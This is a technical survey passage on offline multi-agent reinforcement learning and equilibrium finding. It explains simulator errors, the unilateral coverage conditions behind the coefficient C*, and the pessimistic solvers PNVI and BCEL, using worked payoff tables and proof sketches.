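Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts inherited from MBPO. Suppose that every recorded bargaining session ends by turn three and that each rollout lasts two turns. A rollout can then reach turn five only on its final step, which makes the states there what Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach. The learner uses its estimated value of turn five to update turn four, but no rollout continues from turn five to correct that estimate. Since the policy moves towards high estimates, it moves towards the states whose values are most exaggerated. The same error arises with unrecorded actions in Q-learning, except that here the learner has no experience of any action from the state.

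They confirmed the explanation in a simple two-dimensional task, where full episodes lasted 30 steps and rollouts lasted 10. Supplying correct values only at the edge-of-reach states fixed the failure, although these were just 0.4% of the states used in training. On D4RL, the inflated values they saw would have required rewards of about 10⁸, but the rewards in the learned simulator stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

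RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate for each target, which lowers values at states where the rollouts have not trained the networks. Sims and colleagues found that MOBILE-style penalties tend to be high at the same states, so these penalties may have worked largely by accident. They note that learned simulators for these robot benchmarks are very accurate, but that other tasks may suffer from both simulator error and overestimated values at untrained states.

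The method without explicit conservatism that Ni and colleagues tested on bandits uses much longer rollouts, so that the doubtful value estimate at the final state matters less. After H simulated steps, that estimate is multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 95% of its size after five steps and 13% after 200. Their rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. They train 100 simulators, use one of them throughout each rollout, and stop when the simulators' disagreement exceeds the highest level found on the dataset. They also rescale the signals inside each network at every step to keep long predictions from exploding. The method uses disagreement as a measure of uncertainty to decide when to end a rollout, but does not lower any reward.

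Ni and colleagues' method needed long rollouts. When they shortened the rollouts by lowering the stopping threshold so that 10% of recorded actions would exceed it, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80 to 23, and the estimated values rose far above the real returns. The best conservative method averaged 84 on those datasets. The gap was much larger on six maze datasets, where Ni and colleagues' method averaged 29 and the best conservative method 65. Their method was also weak on medium-quality data with narrow coverage, where it ranked among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 for a hopping robot with data from one mediocre policy, but strong penalties lowered the average.

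Many games in offline game solving are short enough to avoid the edge-of-reach problem. A bargaining session lasts at most ten turns, and a hand of small-scale poker lasts even fewer, so a solver can simulate each game to its end. The simulator still makes errors, and they do more harm when there are several players.

### False and missed deviations

Suppose the buyer in the billing game has a third tactic, disputing the bill, that nobody recorded. A dispute costs the buyer 2.5, but the simulator predicts a cost of 0.5.

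| | Buyer pays | Buyer audits | Buyer disputes (simulated) | Buyer disputes (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier pads | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Supplier is honest | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

At the true equilibrium found earlier, the average payment is 1.5. In the simulator, the buyer seems able to save 1 by disputing. Because of this false profitable deviation, the solver assigns the true equilibrium a regret of 1 instead of 0 and rejects it.

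PSRO then adds disputing to the buyer's list. In the enlarged empirical game, the buyer always disputes, and the supplier collects 0.5 whether it pads or bills honestly. In one equilibrium of this game, the supplier pads three in four bills instead of one in four. The supplier's next response will train only against disputes, which real buyers would have no reason to make. If the solver stops here, a real buyer can audit every bill and pay only 0.5 on average, a third of what the supplier's true equilibrium strategy secures. The simulator's only error was about a buyer's tactic, but it also leads the solver to a bad strategy for the supplier.

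The opposite error is to miss a profitable deviation. Suppose the dataset contains only buyers who pay, and the simulator predicts that auditing a padded bill costs 4 when it actually costs 0. Padding and paying then look like an equilibrium because neither player seems to gain by changing, so the estimated duality gap is 0 when the true gap is 3. A single learner who overlooks a good action loses only what that action would have earned, but in a game the overlooked action may belong to an opponent, who can use it against the strategy the solver recommends.

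Regret is the largest gain from any deviation, so random errors in the simulator's estimates of those gains tend to inflate it. If 40 deviations from a true equilibrium each gain exactly 0, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the equilibrium appears to have a regret of about 2.2 on average. When the solver compares candidate solutions and keeps the one with the lowest estimated regret, it favours those whose profitable deviations the simulator undervalues.

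One unseen payoff can change a game's equilibrium. Li and colleagues construct a small game in which each player has two actions and the data omit one of the four outcomes. In the real equilibrium, each player always chooses their first action. If the simulator assigns both players a payoff of zero for the missing outcome, each player chooses their first action only three-quarters of the time in equilibrium. In a second game, a wrong guess about the missing outcome creates an equilibrium that the real game does not have.

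### Offline Equilibrium Finding

Li and colleagues still chose to use a simulator. They argue that recorded actions alone cannot show how close a strategy is to equilibrium, because that depends on what other combinations of actions would have earned. Single-agent methods such as MOPO treat the opponent as part of the environment, so a solver using them would need a new simulator each time the opponent's strategy changed. Li and colleagues instead train one simulator for all players. It predicts legal actions and whether the game has ended, as well as next states and rewards. They do not penalise its uncertain predictions.

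A solver made for ordinary simulators can then run on the learned one. OEF-PSRO runs PSRO this way, and OEF-CFR runs counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for poker. At each decision point, CFR keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium. OEF-CFR takes both the next states and the final payoffs from the learned simulator, so any error in either affects the regrets. A third version, OEF-JPSRO, looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared random plan and none would gain by opting out beforehand.

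The experiments used four types of dataset:

- Random data came from players who chose among their legal actions uniformly.
- Learning data came from the games that an ordinary solver played while it was approaching an equilibrium.
- Expert data came from players who followed an equilibrium strategy, or a good approximation where the solver had no guarantee of finding one.
- Hybrid data mixed random and expert games in different proportions, to imitate records of unknown origin.

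Li and colleagues tested mainly on Kuhn poker, which has a very small deck, and on the somewhat larger Leduc poker. In the two-player versions, the solvers did well on random data, which show the results of many different actions. They did somewhat worse on expert data, which contain little about what happens after bad moves because equilibrium players avoid them. OEF-PSRO and OEF-CFR got almost the same results in Kuhn poker, which suggests that simulator quality mattered more than the choice of solver. More data also brought the solutions closer to equilibrium. Results were unstable with three or more players, but counterfactual regret minimisation has no guarantee in such games even with a perfect simulator.

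The comparison included two single-agent methods, MOPO and BAIL. BAIL estimates the value of recorded actions and imitates the best ones. On hybrid data from both poker games, both methods ended further from equilibrium than Li and colleagues' full method, and MOPO's results varied widely whatever the data. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the two methods optimise each player's policy separately. The experiment is therefore evidence against solving a game one player at a time. It does not show whether a MOPO-style penalty would help inside a game solver, which Nguyen and Wellman later tested.

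The full method also includes behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions. Cloning does well on expert data, where the simulator is weakest, and badly on random data. Li and colleagues mix the cloned policy with the solver's policy, giving the cloned one a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight rose with the share of expert data, and the mixture came closer to equilibrium than either policy alone in all their tests. They prove that, if cloning is accurate, the mixture can do at least as well as the strategy that produced the data, since a weight of 1 reproduces that strategy. Without cloning, their guarantee of reaching an equilibrium requires data on every action in every state.

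Li and colleagues, however, chose the weight using the real game rather than the dataset. They tried eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, measured how much an opponent could exploit each mixture in the real game, and kept the best. Because 0 and 1 were among the options, the selected mixture could not be more exploitable than either policy alone. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by performance in the real environment, which they describe as common practice in offline benchmarks. A solver with only a dataset would have to estimate exploitability in the learned simulator, where false and missed deviations would also distort the choice of weight. Li and colleagues leave open whether good weights can be chosen using the simulator.

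## What must the data contain for an equilibrium to be found?

Data on one good policy are enough for a single learner. Cui and Du found that solving a two-player zero-sum game requires data both on the equilibrium and on what happens when either player alone departs from it.

### A cell, a cross and a full table

When two players each choose one action at the same moment, every pair of actions is a cell in a payoff table. Suppose that in equilibrium each player always uses the same action. Cui and Du's three conditions on the data then look like this:

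- Under single-strategy coverage, the data contain the equilibrium itself, which is one cell.
- Under unilateral coverage, the data contain every outcome in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. These outcomes fill the equilibrium's row and column, which Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, draw as a cross.
- Under uniform coverage, the data contain the full table.

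With ten actions per player, the conditions require 1, 19 and 100 cells.

The cross covers more of the table when the equilibrium mixes several actions, because it includes the row or column of each one. In the billing game, both players mix both actions, so the cross is the whole table. A record of buyers who always pay is missing half of it.

In longer games, the coverage conditions also apply to states. If equilibrium negotiators always settle on turn one, data from equilibrium play end there. Unilateral coverage also requires sessions, through turn ten, in which one negotiator keeps to the equilibrium strategy while the other refuses, stalls or makes absurd demands, but it doesn't require sessions in which both deviate.

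### The coefficient C*

Checking only whether an outcome appears in the data is a crude test, since one example among a million records is of little use. Cui and Du's coefficient C* measures how well the data cover the cross, meaning the outcomes in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. It extends the coefficient of the same name for a single learner.

Let d_h^{μ,ν}(s, a, b) be the probability that the players are in state s at step h and choose actions a and b, if they use strategies μ and ν. Let d_h^ρ(s, a, b) be the same probability under ρ, the behaviour policy. Then

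C* = min over equilibria (μ*, ν*) of the largest value of d_h^{μ*,ν}(s, a, b) / d_h^ρ(s, a, b) or d_h^{μ,ν*}(s, a, b) / d_h^ρ(s, a, b),

where the largest value is over all steps, states, actions and deviating strategies μ and ν. If a game has several equilibria, the one that the data cover best counts.

Suppose suppliers in the billing data padded half their bills and buyers audited 2% of all bills at random. Audits of honest bills then make up 1% of the data. If the supplier keeps to its equilibrium strategy of billing honestly three times in four and the buyer switches to auditing everything, audits of honest bills make up 75% of play, which is 75 times their share of the data. No other cell has a higher ratio, so C* is 75. C* would be infinite if the data contained no audits.

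For a single learner, the coefficient C* can be as low as 1. In a one-move game where each player's equilibrium strategy is a single action, C* is at least the number of cells in the cross, meaning the cells where at least one player plays their equilibrium action. This is because a deviating player can move all play into any one of those cells, while the data must be divided among them. If each player has ten actions, the cross has 19 cells, so C* is at least 19.

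Random play gives every sequence of moves some probability, but that probability can be very small. If two players each choose between two actions ten times in a row, any particular sequence of moves occurs about once in a million games. When the state includes the whole history, C* can therefore be about a million.

Cui and Du proved that a finite C* is enough to find an equilibrium. The duality gap of their pessimistic solver shrinks in proportion to √(C*/n) as the number of recorded games n grows.

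### One missing cell

To show that the condition cannot be relaxed in general, Cui and Du use two games that differ in one payoff. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 in Game 1, 1 in Game 2 | 0.75 |

In Game 1, the column player does better with b1 whatever the row player does. The row player's best reply is a1, so the only equilibrium is (a1, b1). In Game 2, the row player does better with a2 whatever the column player does. The column player's best reply is b2, so the only equilibrium is (a2, b2).

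The dataset contains every pair except (a2, b1), in equal numbers. It therefore includes both equilibria, and in each game it lacks only one cell of the cross. The two games produce identical data, and more records would only repeat the same three payoffs, so an algorithm must give the same answer for both. Let p be the probability of a1 in that answer and q the probability of b1.

1. In Game 1, the row player could earn 0.5 − 0.25q against the recommended column strategy by always choosing a1. The column player could hold the recommended row strategy to 0.25p by always choosing b1. The duality gap is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q).
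2. In Game 2, the row player could earn 0.75 + 0.25q by always choosing a2. The column player could hold the recommended row strategy to 0.75 − 0.25p by always choosing b2. The duality gap is therefore at least 0.25(p + q).
3. These two bounds add up to 0.5 for every p and q, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games.

An algorithm that picks its answer at random does no better, because the same sum holds on average. Recommending that both players choose by coin toss gives a gap of 0.25 in both games, so 0.25 is the best possible guarantee. Guessing that the game is Game 1 and recommending (a1, b1) gives a gap of 0 if the guess is right and 0.75 if it is wrong.

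The argument extends to any number of actions by adding rows with payoff 0 and columns with payoff 1. Cui and Du note that it also holds when the players take turns, so the difficulty does not come from simultaneous moves.

### Why one learner needs less

Suppose a machine that always plays b1 replaced the column player. The row player would then be a single learner with one recorded action, a1, which gives a reward of 0.25. In Game 1 this is the best action, and a pessimistic learner finds it. In Game 2 the best action is a2, which the learner misses. It still gets the 0.25 it expected, which is all that single-learner theory guarantees.

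Against a real opponent, the row player cannot rely on recorded payoffs in this way. In the data, a2 yields 0.75 against b2, and a2 is the equilibrium action in Game 2. In Game 1, however, the column player can answer a2 with b1 and cut the payoff to 0. The value of a recorded action therefore depends on a reply that is missing from the data.

With the whole cross, a solver can check both players' alternatives. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, show this with a pair of three-by-three games whose payoffs range from −1 to 1. They start with data on only two cells, one game's equilibrium and the other's, and both cells pay 0. Whatever an algorithm recommends, the duality gaps in the two games add up to at least 2, so one of them is at least 1. Then they add the rest of the cross for one of the games:

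| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | ? | −1 | ? |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a3 | ? | −1 | ? |

The row player would get −1 instead of 0 by leaving a2, and the column player would lose 1 instead of 0 by leaving b2. So (a2, b2) is an equilibrium whatever the four missing payoffs are.

Knowing that the data came from equilibrium players helps in a one-move game, where a solver can copy them, but it may not help in a longer game. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves that in some two-player zero-sum Markov games, no algorithm can recover an equilibrium from equilibrium play alone, even with unlimited records. For example, if the recorded negotiators always settled on turn one, the data don't show how they would have answered a refusal. An opponent can then refuse on purpose and exploit a copy that answers badly. Li and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can recover an equilibrium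 from expert data, but they assume that the clone reproduces the experts' strategy exactly, which in a long game includes situations the data never show.

### Coverage when similar moves share information

Zhong and colleagues' main results are for linear Markov games, the two-player version of linear Markov decision processes, where features describe the state and both players' actions. In these games, data on one move can be informative about another. If the features of a $40 offer lie halfway between those of a $35 and a $45 offer, enough data on those two will also cover the $40 offer.

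Counting visits would miss this, so Zhong and colleagues define relative uncertainty. It is the total uncertainty over all steps of the game when one player follows an equilibrium and the other plays to make that total as large as possible. If there are several equilibria, they use the one that gives the smallest total. In the three-by-three game above, relative uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of records for the cell in the cross with the fewest records. Records outside the cross don't affect it. With 900 records spread evenly over the table, n is 100 and the relative uncertainty is about 0.1. If 896 of the records are of the equilibrium and the other four cells of the cross have one each, it is about 0.7.

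They proved that their solver's duality gap is at most relative uncertainty times a factor that depends mainly on the number of features and steps. They also proved that every algorithm has some linear game and dataset on which its average gap is at least a constant fraction of relative uncertainty. Only one player's first move matters in the games they use for this lower bound, so the bound shows how quickly errors can shrink, but the reason the data must include deviations comes from the three-by-three games.

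### What "necessary" means

Cui and Du call unilateral coverage necessary because no weaker condition works for every game. Their theorem is about a class of games and datasets in which the data lack at most one deviation and cover the others reasonably well. For every algorithm, this class contains a game in which the algorithm's output has a duality gap of at least 0.25, however much data there are. Zhong and colleagues' three-by-three example doesn't establish this, because its data include the centre of the cross but none of the rest.

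Some games with a missing deviation can still be solved without contradicting the theorem. If a1's payoff had been 1 against both b1 and b2, and 1 were the highest possible payoff, then (a1, b1) would have been an equilibrium whatever the missing payoff was. Cui and Du acknowledge that a different condition, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, might also work. Zhang, Bai and Jiang proved a guarantee that matches unilateral coverage in the worst case and needs less data in some easier games.

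Recent papers still use the condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to games with any number of players and describes uniform coverage as rarely possible in practice. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts C* to games in which players have private information.

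Nobody can locate the cross without knowing the equilibrium at its centre, so *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the condition circular. Cui and Du's solver does not need to know C*, so it can still succeed when the data are good enough, but its user cannot calculate in advance how good the solution will be.

In a small game, it is sometimes possible to check a proposed solution afterwards. If the data contain the whole cross around it and no player can gain by deviating, it is an equilibrium. The two-by-two data don't allow this check, because the missing cell is on the cross of both candidates.

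### Why a simulator needs the full table

Li and colleagues proved that unilateral coverage is not enough for their simulator-based method, which needs uniform coverage. The following zero-sum game shows why. The row player again wants a high payoff.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | −1 | 1 |

The pair (a1, b1) is an equilibrium, and its cross contains every cell except (a2, b2). Suppose the data contain the cross and the simulator predicts 0 for the missing cell. Then (a1, b2) is also an equilibrium in the simulator, because the row player seems to gain nothing by switching to a2. If the solver recommends (a1, b2), a real row player can switch to a2 and earn 1, so the duality gap is 1. Li and colleagues' counterexample has the same structure.

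The simulator-based method needs more data because it treats predicted payoffs like recorded ones. Cui and Du's solver counts the records behind each payoff, so when a cell is missing from the data, it can estimate its value conservatively. Needing full coverage is therefore a limitation of the simulator-based method, since other solvers can find an equilibrium with less data.

Li and colleagues also proved that unilateral coverage is enough to compute an equilibrium if the recorded part of the game has only one. In general-sum games, however, a simulator can add a false equilibrium outside the cross. Suppose both players get 1 at (a1, b1), 0 if only one of them deviates, and −1 if both do. The only equilibrium is (a1, b1). If the data don't include the double deviation and the simulator predicts 2 for each player there, (a2, b2) looks like a second equilibrium. A solver that selects the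 equilibrium with the highest payoffs would choose it.

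## What should a game solver be pessimistic about?

A single learner only has to be cautious about the return of its own policy. A game solver can be cautious either by using low estimates of what each player's strategy will earn or by using high estimates of what each player could gain by deviating. Cui and Du took the first approach for two-player zero-sum games. Zhang and colleagues took the second in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, for games with any number of players. The two approaches are nearly the same in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games a solver that uses low estimates can miss a profitable deviation.

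### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

In a two-player zero-sum game, the maximiser tries to raise the same payoff that the minimiser tries to lower, so a low estimate is pessimistic for the maximiser but optimistic for the minimiser. If a solver assigned a payoff of 0 to every unrecorded outcome, the minimiser would aim for those outcomes because they would appear to have the lowest payoff.

Cui and Du's Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration (PNVI) keeps two sets of estimates, low ones for choosing the maximiser's strategy and high ones for choosing the minimiser's. Like pessimistic value iteration for a single learner, it handles a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and works backwards from the last step. It first splits the dataset into H equal parts and uses one part per step, which keeps the estimates at one step statistically independent of those at later steps. When it reaches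 step h, it has a lower value Lₕ₊₁ and an upper value Uₕ₊₁ for each possible next state. It then does three things.

1. For every state s and pair of actions (a, b), it computes

   Lₕ(s, a, b) = r̂ + (average of Lₕ₊₁ over the recorded next states) − Γ

   Uₕ(s, a, b) = r̂ + (average of Uₕ₊₁ over the recorded next states) + Γ,

   where r̂ is the recorded reward. It raises any negative L to 0 and cuts any U above H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
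2. In each state, it treats the numbers Lₕ(s, a, b) as the payoff table of a one-move game and finds an equilibrium. The value of that game becomes Lₕ(s), and the maximiser's half of the equilibrium goes into the recommended strategy μ̂.
3. It does the same with the numbers Uₕ(s, a, b). The value becomes Uₕ(s), and the minimiser's half goes into the recommended strategy ν̂.

The adjustment Γ, which Cui and Du call a bonus, depends on the number n of times that the data contain this pair of actions in this state at this step:

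Γ = 4 √( H² ln(HSAB/δ) / n ).

S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. If n is 0, the formula uses 1 instead, and the trimming in step 1 then sets L to 0 and U to its maximum.

These adjustments are large. In a one-move game with two actions per player and δ = 0.05, Γ is about 8.4/√n. An outcome with 70 records or fewer therefore gets the same estimates as one with no records, and Γ falls to 0.1 only at about 7,000 records. With four outcomes, the bandit formula given earlier would subtract only about 1.6/√n, so much of the extra caution comes from constants chosen for the proof.

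The computation is fast because a one-move zero-sum game is easy to solve. Zhong and colleagues designed a similar algorithm for linear Markov games. It fits the lower and upper estimates by regression on the features of the state and actions, and adjusts them most for moves whose features differ most from those in the data.

### A bound from the data alone

PNVI also bounds its own error. With probability at least 1 − δ, L₁ at the starting state is a lower bound on the value μ̂ achieves against any opponent, and U₁ at that state is an upper bound on the value any opponent can achieve against ν̂. Cui and Du prove this by working backward from the end of the game, where both values are 0.

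1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates before adjustment are off by at most Γ, for every state, pair of actions and step at once.
2. Suppose Lₕ₊₁ is a floor on what μ̂ earns from every state at step h + 1. After the subtraction of Γ, Lₕ(s, a, b) is then no higher than the true value of playing a and b and continuing with μ̂ against the best possible opponent.
3. In the table of lower estimates, the minimiser's equilibrium strategy already holds μ̂ to the lowest payoff it can. The real opponent's best response can't do better in that table, and the true payoffs are at least as high as those in the table. Lₕ(s) is therefore a floor too.

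The same argument with the signs reversed gives the ceiling. The duality gap is the most the maximiser could earn against ν̂ minus the least the minimiser could concede against μ̂, so

duality gap of (μ̂, ν̂) ≤ U₁ − L₁.

Everything on the right side of the inequality comes from the dataset. The inequality holds without any assumption about coverage, but the bound is large when the data are poor. A user of PNVI can therefore find out how bad its recommendation might be without knowing C*. A learned simulator offers no such bound. The bound holds only if the states fit in a table, the records come from the game the players will face, and the user knows the range of the rewards.

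The billing game shows how this works with mixed strategies. Suppose the data establish exactly what happens when the buyer pays, but give each audit payoff only to within 0.5. The recorded averages happen to be correct, and no payoff can be negative.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer audits (lower) | Buyer audits (true) | Buyer audits (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier pads | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supplier is honest | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

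With the lower estimates, the supplier's equilibrium strategy is to pad one bill in seven, and the game is worth 1.29. With the upper estimates, the buyer pays half the time and the game is worth 1.75. The data therefore bound the duality gap at 0.46. The true gap is 0.21, because a supplier can earn 1.5 against this buyer, and a buyer can hold this supplier to 1.29 by always paying. The buyer's strategy matches the true equilibrium, so all of the error comes from the supplier, who pads one bill in seven instead of one in four.

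### Why PNVI needs every deviation

The computable bound doesn't show in advance how much data PNVI needs. To estimate that, Cui and Du compare each player's strategy with the game's value V*. The duality gap is the amount by which μ̂ may fall short of V* plus the amount by which ν̂ may let an opponent exceed it, so a solver for two-player zero-sum games can treat the players separately.

Let μ* be the maximiser's strategy in a true equilibrium, and let ν′ be the minimiser's half of the equilibria that PNVI found in its lower tables. PNVI does not recommend ν′, but the proof uses it. If V(μ, ν) is the true value of a pair of strategies, then

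V* − (the least μ̂ can earn) ≤ V(μ*, ν′) − L₁ ≤ 2 E[ total Γ when μ* plays ν′ ].

The first inequality holds because μ* earns at least V* against any opponent, and L₁ is a lower bound on what μ̂ earns. The second holds because μ̂ is a best response to ν′ in the lower tables, so replacing it there with μ* cannot raise the estimate. The remaining difference at each step is at most 2Γ, because the estimation error and the deliberate subtraction each contribute at most Γ.

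For a single learner, the corresponding bound contains only the penalties along the optimal policy. In a game, the penalties lie along the play of μ* against ν′, and ν′ depends on the data. ν′ tends to lead play towards outcomes with low lower estimates, which include poorly recorded outcomes. Since these outcomes aren't known beforehand, the usual way to keep the bound small is to have data on μ* against every possible opponent. The minimiser needs the same for its own equilibrium strategy. Together, these two requirements are called unilateral coverage.

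If n now stands for the number of recorded games, the duality gap is of order

√( C* S A B H⁵ / n ),

ignoring logarithms. Cui and Du also give a refined version with H³ in place of H⁵. It runs PNVI on a third of the data to get rough values, then uses the rest to estimate those values and a small correction more precisely. It also bases Γ on how much the next state's value varies in the data instead of on the largest possible range. For a game of ten steps, this cuts the required data by a factor of about 100, apart from constants and logarithms, once n is at least C* S A B H⁴.

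No algorithm can improve the dependence on C*, S or H in general, because a matching lower bound exists for single-learner tasks, which are games where one player has only one action. Cui and Du left open whether the factor AB, the number of joint actions, is necessary.

### How low values can hide a deviation

In general-sum games, a solver has to compare what each player earns with what that player could earn by switching strategies, because these games have no single value to measure players against. Low estimates are dangerous in this comparison because they also apply to the alternatives, which can make a profitable switch look unprofitable.

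In this invented game, payoffs can range from 0 to 5. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's. One cell is missing from the data.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| a2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| a3 | ?, ? | 0, 0 |

Suppose a solver fills the missing cell with zeros, the lowest possible values, and looks for an equilibrium. Both (a1, b1) and (a2, b2) qualify, and (a1, b1) has higher payoffs. But the low estimate can hide a profitable deviation. If a3 actually gives the row player 5 against b1, that player gains 3 by switching to a3, so (a1, b1) is not an equilibrium.

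Now suppose the solver chooses the pair with the lowest worst-case regret, which is the largest regret consistent with the dataset. Worst-case regret is 3 for (a1, b1) and 0 for (a2, b2), because the data contain every deviation from (a2, b2) and none is profitable. The solver therefore recommends (a2, b2), which is an equilibrium whatever the missing payoffs are. However, if the payoff of a3 against b1 is at most 2, (a1, b1) is also an equilibrium and gives the players twice as much. The solver can miss the better equilibrium because worst-case regret depends only on how much players could gain by deviating, regardless of how much they earn.

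A game solver should be pessimistic about regret, which is the value of a deviation minus the value of the current strategy. To avoid underestimating regret, the solver has to use a high estimate for the deviation's value and a low estimate for the current strategy's value. An offline solver cannot try the deviation to check the high estimate. It counts that estimate against the strategies that the deviation would undermine.

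Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, used this idea for general-sum games whose states and actions fit in a table. For each player, they subtract a low estimate of the player's current value from a high estimate of the value of their best deviation, then add up the differences across players. The solver recommends the set of strategies with the smallest total. As far as they knew, no earlier algorithm for offline reinforcement learning had used optimistic estimates.

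### Bellman-Consistent Equilibrium Learning

Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to games too large for a table. Their algorithm, Bellman-Consistent Equilibrium Learning (BCEL), starts with a class of joint policies and, for each player, a class of functions that might describe the player's values. Each function f assigns a value to every state and joint action, as a neural network would.

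A correct value function has to be consistent from one move to the next. If everyone follows π, the value of a move should equal its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state under π. BCEL measures how badly f violates this for player i with

ℒ(g, f) = average over the data of ( g(s, a) − rᵢ − γ f(s′, π) )²

ℰ(f) = ℒ(f, f) − min over g of ℒ(g, f).

Here a is the joint action, s′ is the next state, and f(s′, π) is the average of f over the actions that π would take in s′. Even the correct function has some squared error, because the next state is partly random. Subtracting the smallest error of any function g in the class removes most of this noise.

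BCEL then evaluates every joint policy in these steps.

1. It keeps all the functions with ℰ(f) ≤ β. Zhang and colleagues call this set the version space. The threshold β is proportional to 1/n, plus an allowance for the case where no function in the class is exactly right.
2. It takes the highest and lowest values that these functions give to the policy at the starting state. Call them Uᵢ(π) and Lᵢ(π).
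3. It computes the same two numbers for every joint policy that results when player i alone deviates from π.
4. It estimates the gap of π as the largest value, over all players i and deviations d, of Uᵢ(d) − Lᵢ(π).

The algorithm recommends the policy with the smallest estimated gap. This gap is the largest of any one player's regrets, whereas PNVI bounds the sum of the two players' regrets. The algorithm can also look for coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deviating, even after seeing their own part of the shared plan.

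In a one-move game with a table of payoffs, the version space is easy to describe. The condition becomes

Σ over cells of (nᶜ/n) (f(c) − recorded average)² ≤ β,

where nᶜ is the number of records for cell c. A single cell's estimate can differ from its average by at most √(βn/nᶜ). Since β is proportional to 1/n, this shrinks as 1/√nᶜ, just as PNVI's adjustment does. A cell with no records can take any value in the permitted range. One difference is that all the cells share a single budget for error, so they can't all be at their extremes in the same function.

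The guarantee needs assumptions about the function classes as well as the data. Each class must contain a good approximation to the true values of every policy and every deviation, and it must be able to represent the right-hand side of the consistency condition for any function in it. The gap covers only deviations within the chosen class of policies, so an opponent using a strategy outside that class might gain more.

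### When less than the full cross is enough

Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues compares BCEL's recommendation π̂ with any other policy π in the class. Let Δᵢ(π) = Uᵢ(π) − Lᵢ(π) be the width of player i's interval, which is small when the data cover π well. For a deviation d by player i from π, let gᵢ(d) be the amount by which Uᵢ(d) falls short of the highest upper estimate of any such deviation. If the function classes contain the true values, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

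Gap(π̂) ≤ Gap(π) + maxᵢ min over d of [ Δᵢ(d) + Δᵢ(π) + gᵢ(d) ].

The reasoning is short.

1. The true gap of π̂ is at most its estimated gap, because the estimate overrates the deviations and underrates π̂.
2. The estimated gap of π̂ is at most that of π, because BCEL chose the smallest.
3. For player i, the estimated gap of π is the highest upper estimate of any deviation minus Lᵢ(π). By the definition of gᵢ, this equals Uᵢ(d) + gᵢ(d) − Lᵢ(π) for any d.
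4. Uᵢ(d) exceeds the true value of d by at most Δᵢ(d), and Lᵢ(π) is below the true value of π by at most Δᵢ(π). The true value of d exceeds that of π by at most Gap(π).

If π is an equilibrium, Gap(π) is zero and only the bracket remains. Unilateral coverage keeps Δᵢ small for every deviation, but the theorem takes the minimum over d, so a small bound requires only one suitable deviation per player. The simplest choice is the deviation with the highest upper estimate, for which gᵢ is zero. If the data cover that deviation poorly, another with a narrower interval and a slightly lower upper estimate may give a better bound.

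Zhang and colleagues give the following zero-sum example. In this table the row player is the maximiser. (The paper's text assigns the roles the other way round, but (a1, b1) is then not an equilibrium.)

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

At (a1, b1), either player would lose 0.25 by switching. Suppose 90% of the records are of this pair and 0.1% are of each of the other four cells in its cross. An analysis based on unilateral coverage requires estimating every cell in the cross to the final accuracy ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about 1/(0.001 ε²) records, or 10 million for ε = 0.01.

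BCEL needs far fewer records. It only needs enough records of each deviation to show that the deviation is worse than (a1, b1), which takes about 1/0.001 = 1,000 records in total. After that, each player's most attractive option is to stay at (a1, b1), and only that pair's payoff has to be accurate to within ε. That takes about 1/(0.9 ε²), or 11,000 records, so the total falls by a factor of about 900.

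The saving depends on every deviation earning clearly less than the equilibrium strategy. If a deviation earns almost as much, the solver needs many records to tell the two apart. If the data omit a deviation, its upper estimate usually stays high and its interval wide, so the bound is weak. The theorem is therefore consistent with Cui and Du's proof that no weaker coverage condition works for every game.

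### The cost of searching for low regret

PNVI solves two small zero-sum games per state and step. BCEL has to compare every joint policy in its class with every deviation from it. Zhang and colleagues present BCEL as a result about how much information the data contain, not as a practical program. In a game with 20 states and five actions per player, each player has about 10¹⁴ policies that always take the same action in the same state, so two players have about 10²⁸ pairs, before counting policies that randomise.

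Cui and Du's method for general-sum games has the same difficulty. It can quickly compute the high and low estimates for one set of strategies, but finding the set with the smallest total may require checking every set. They relate this to a known result that approximating a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even when every payoff is known. Nobody has an efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems.

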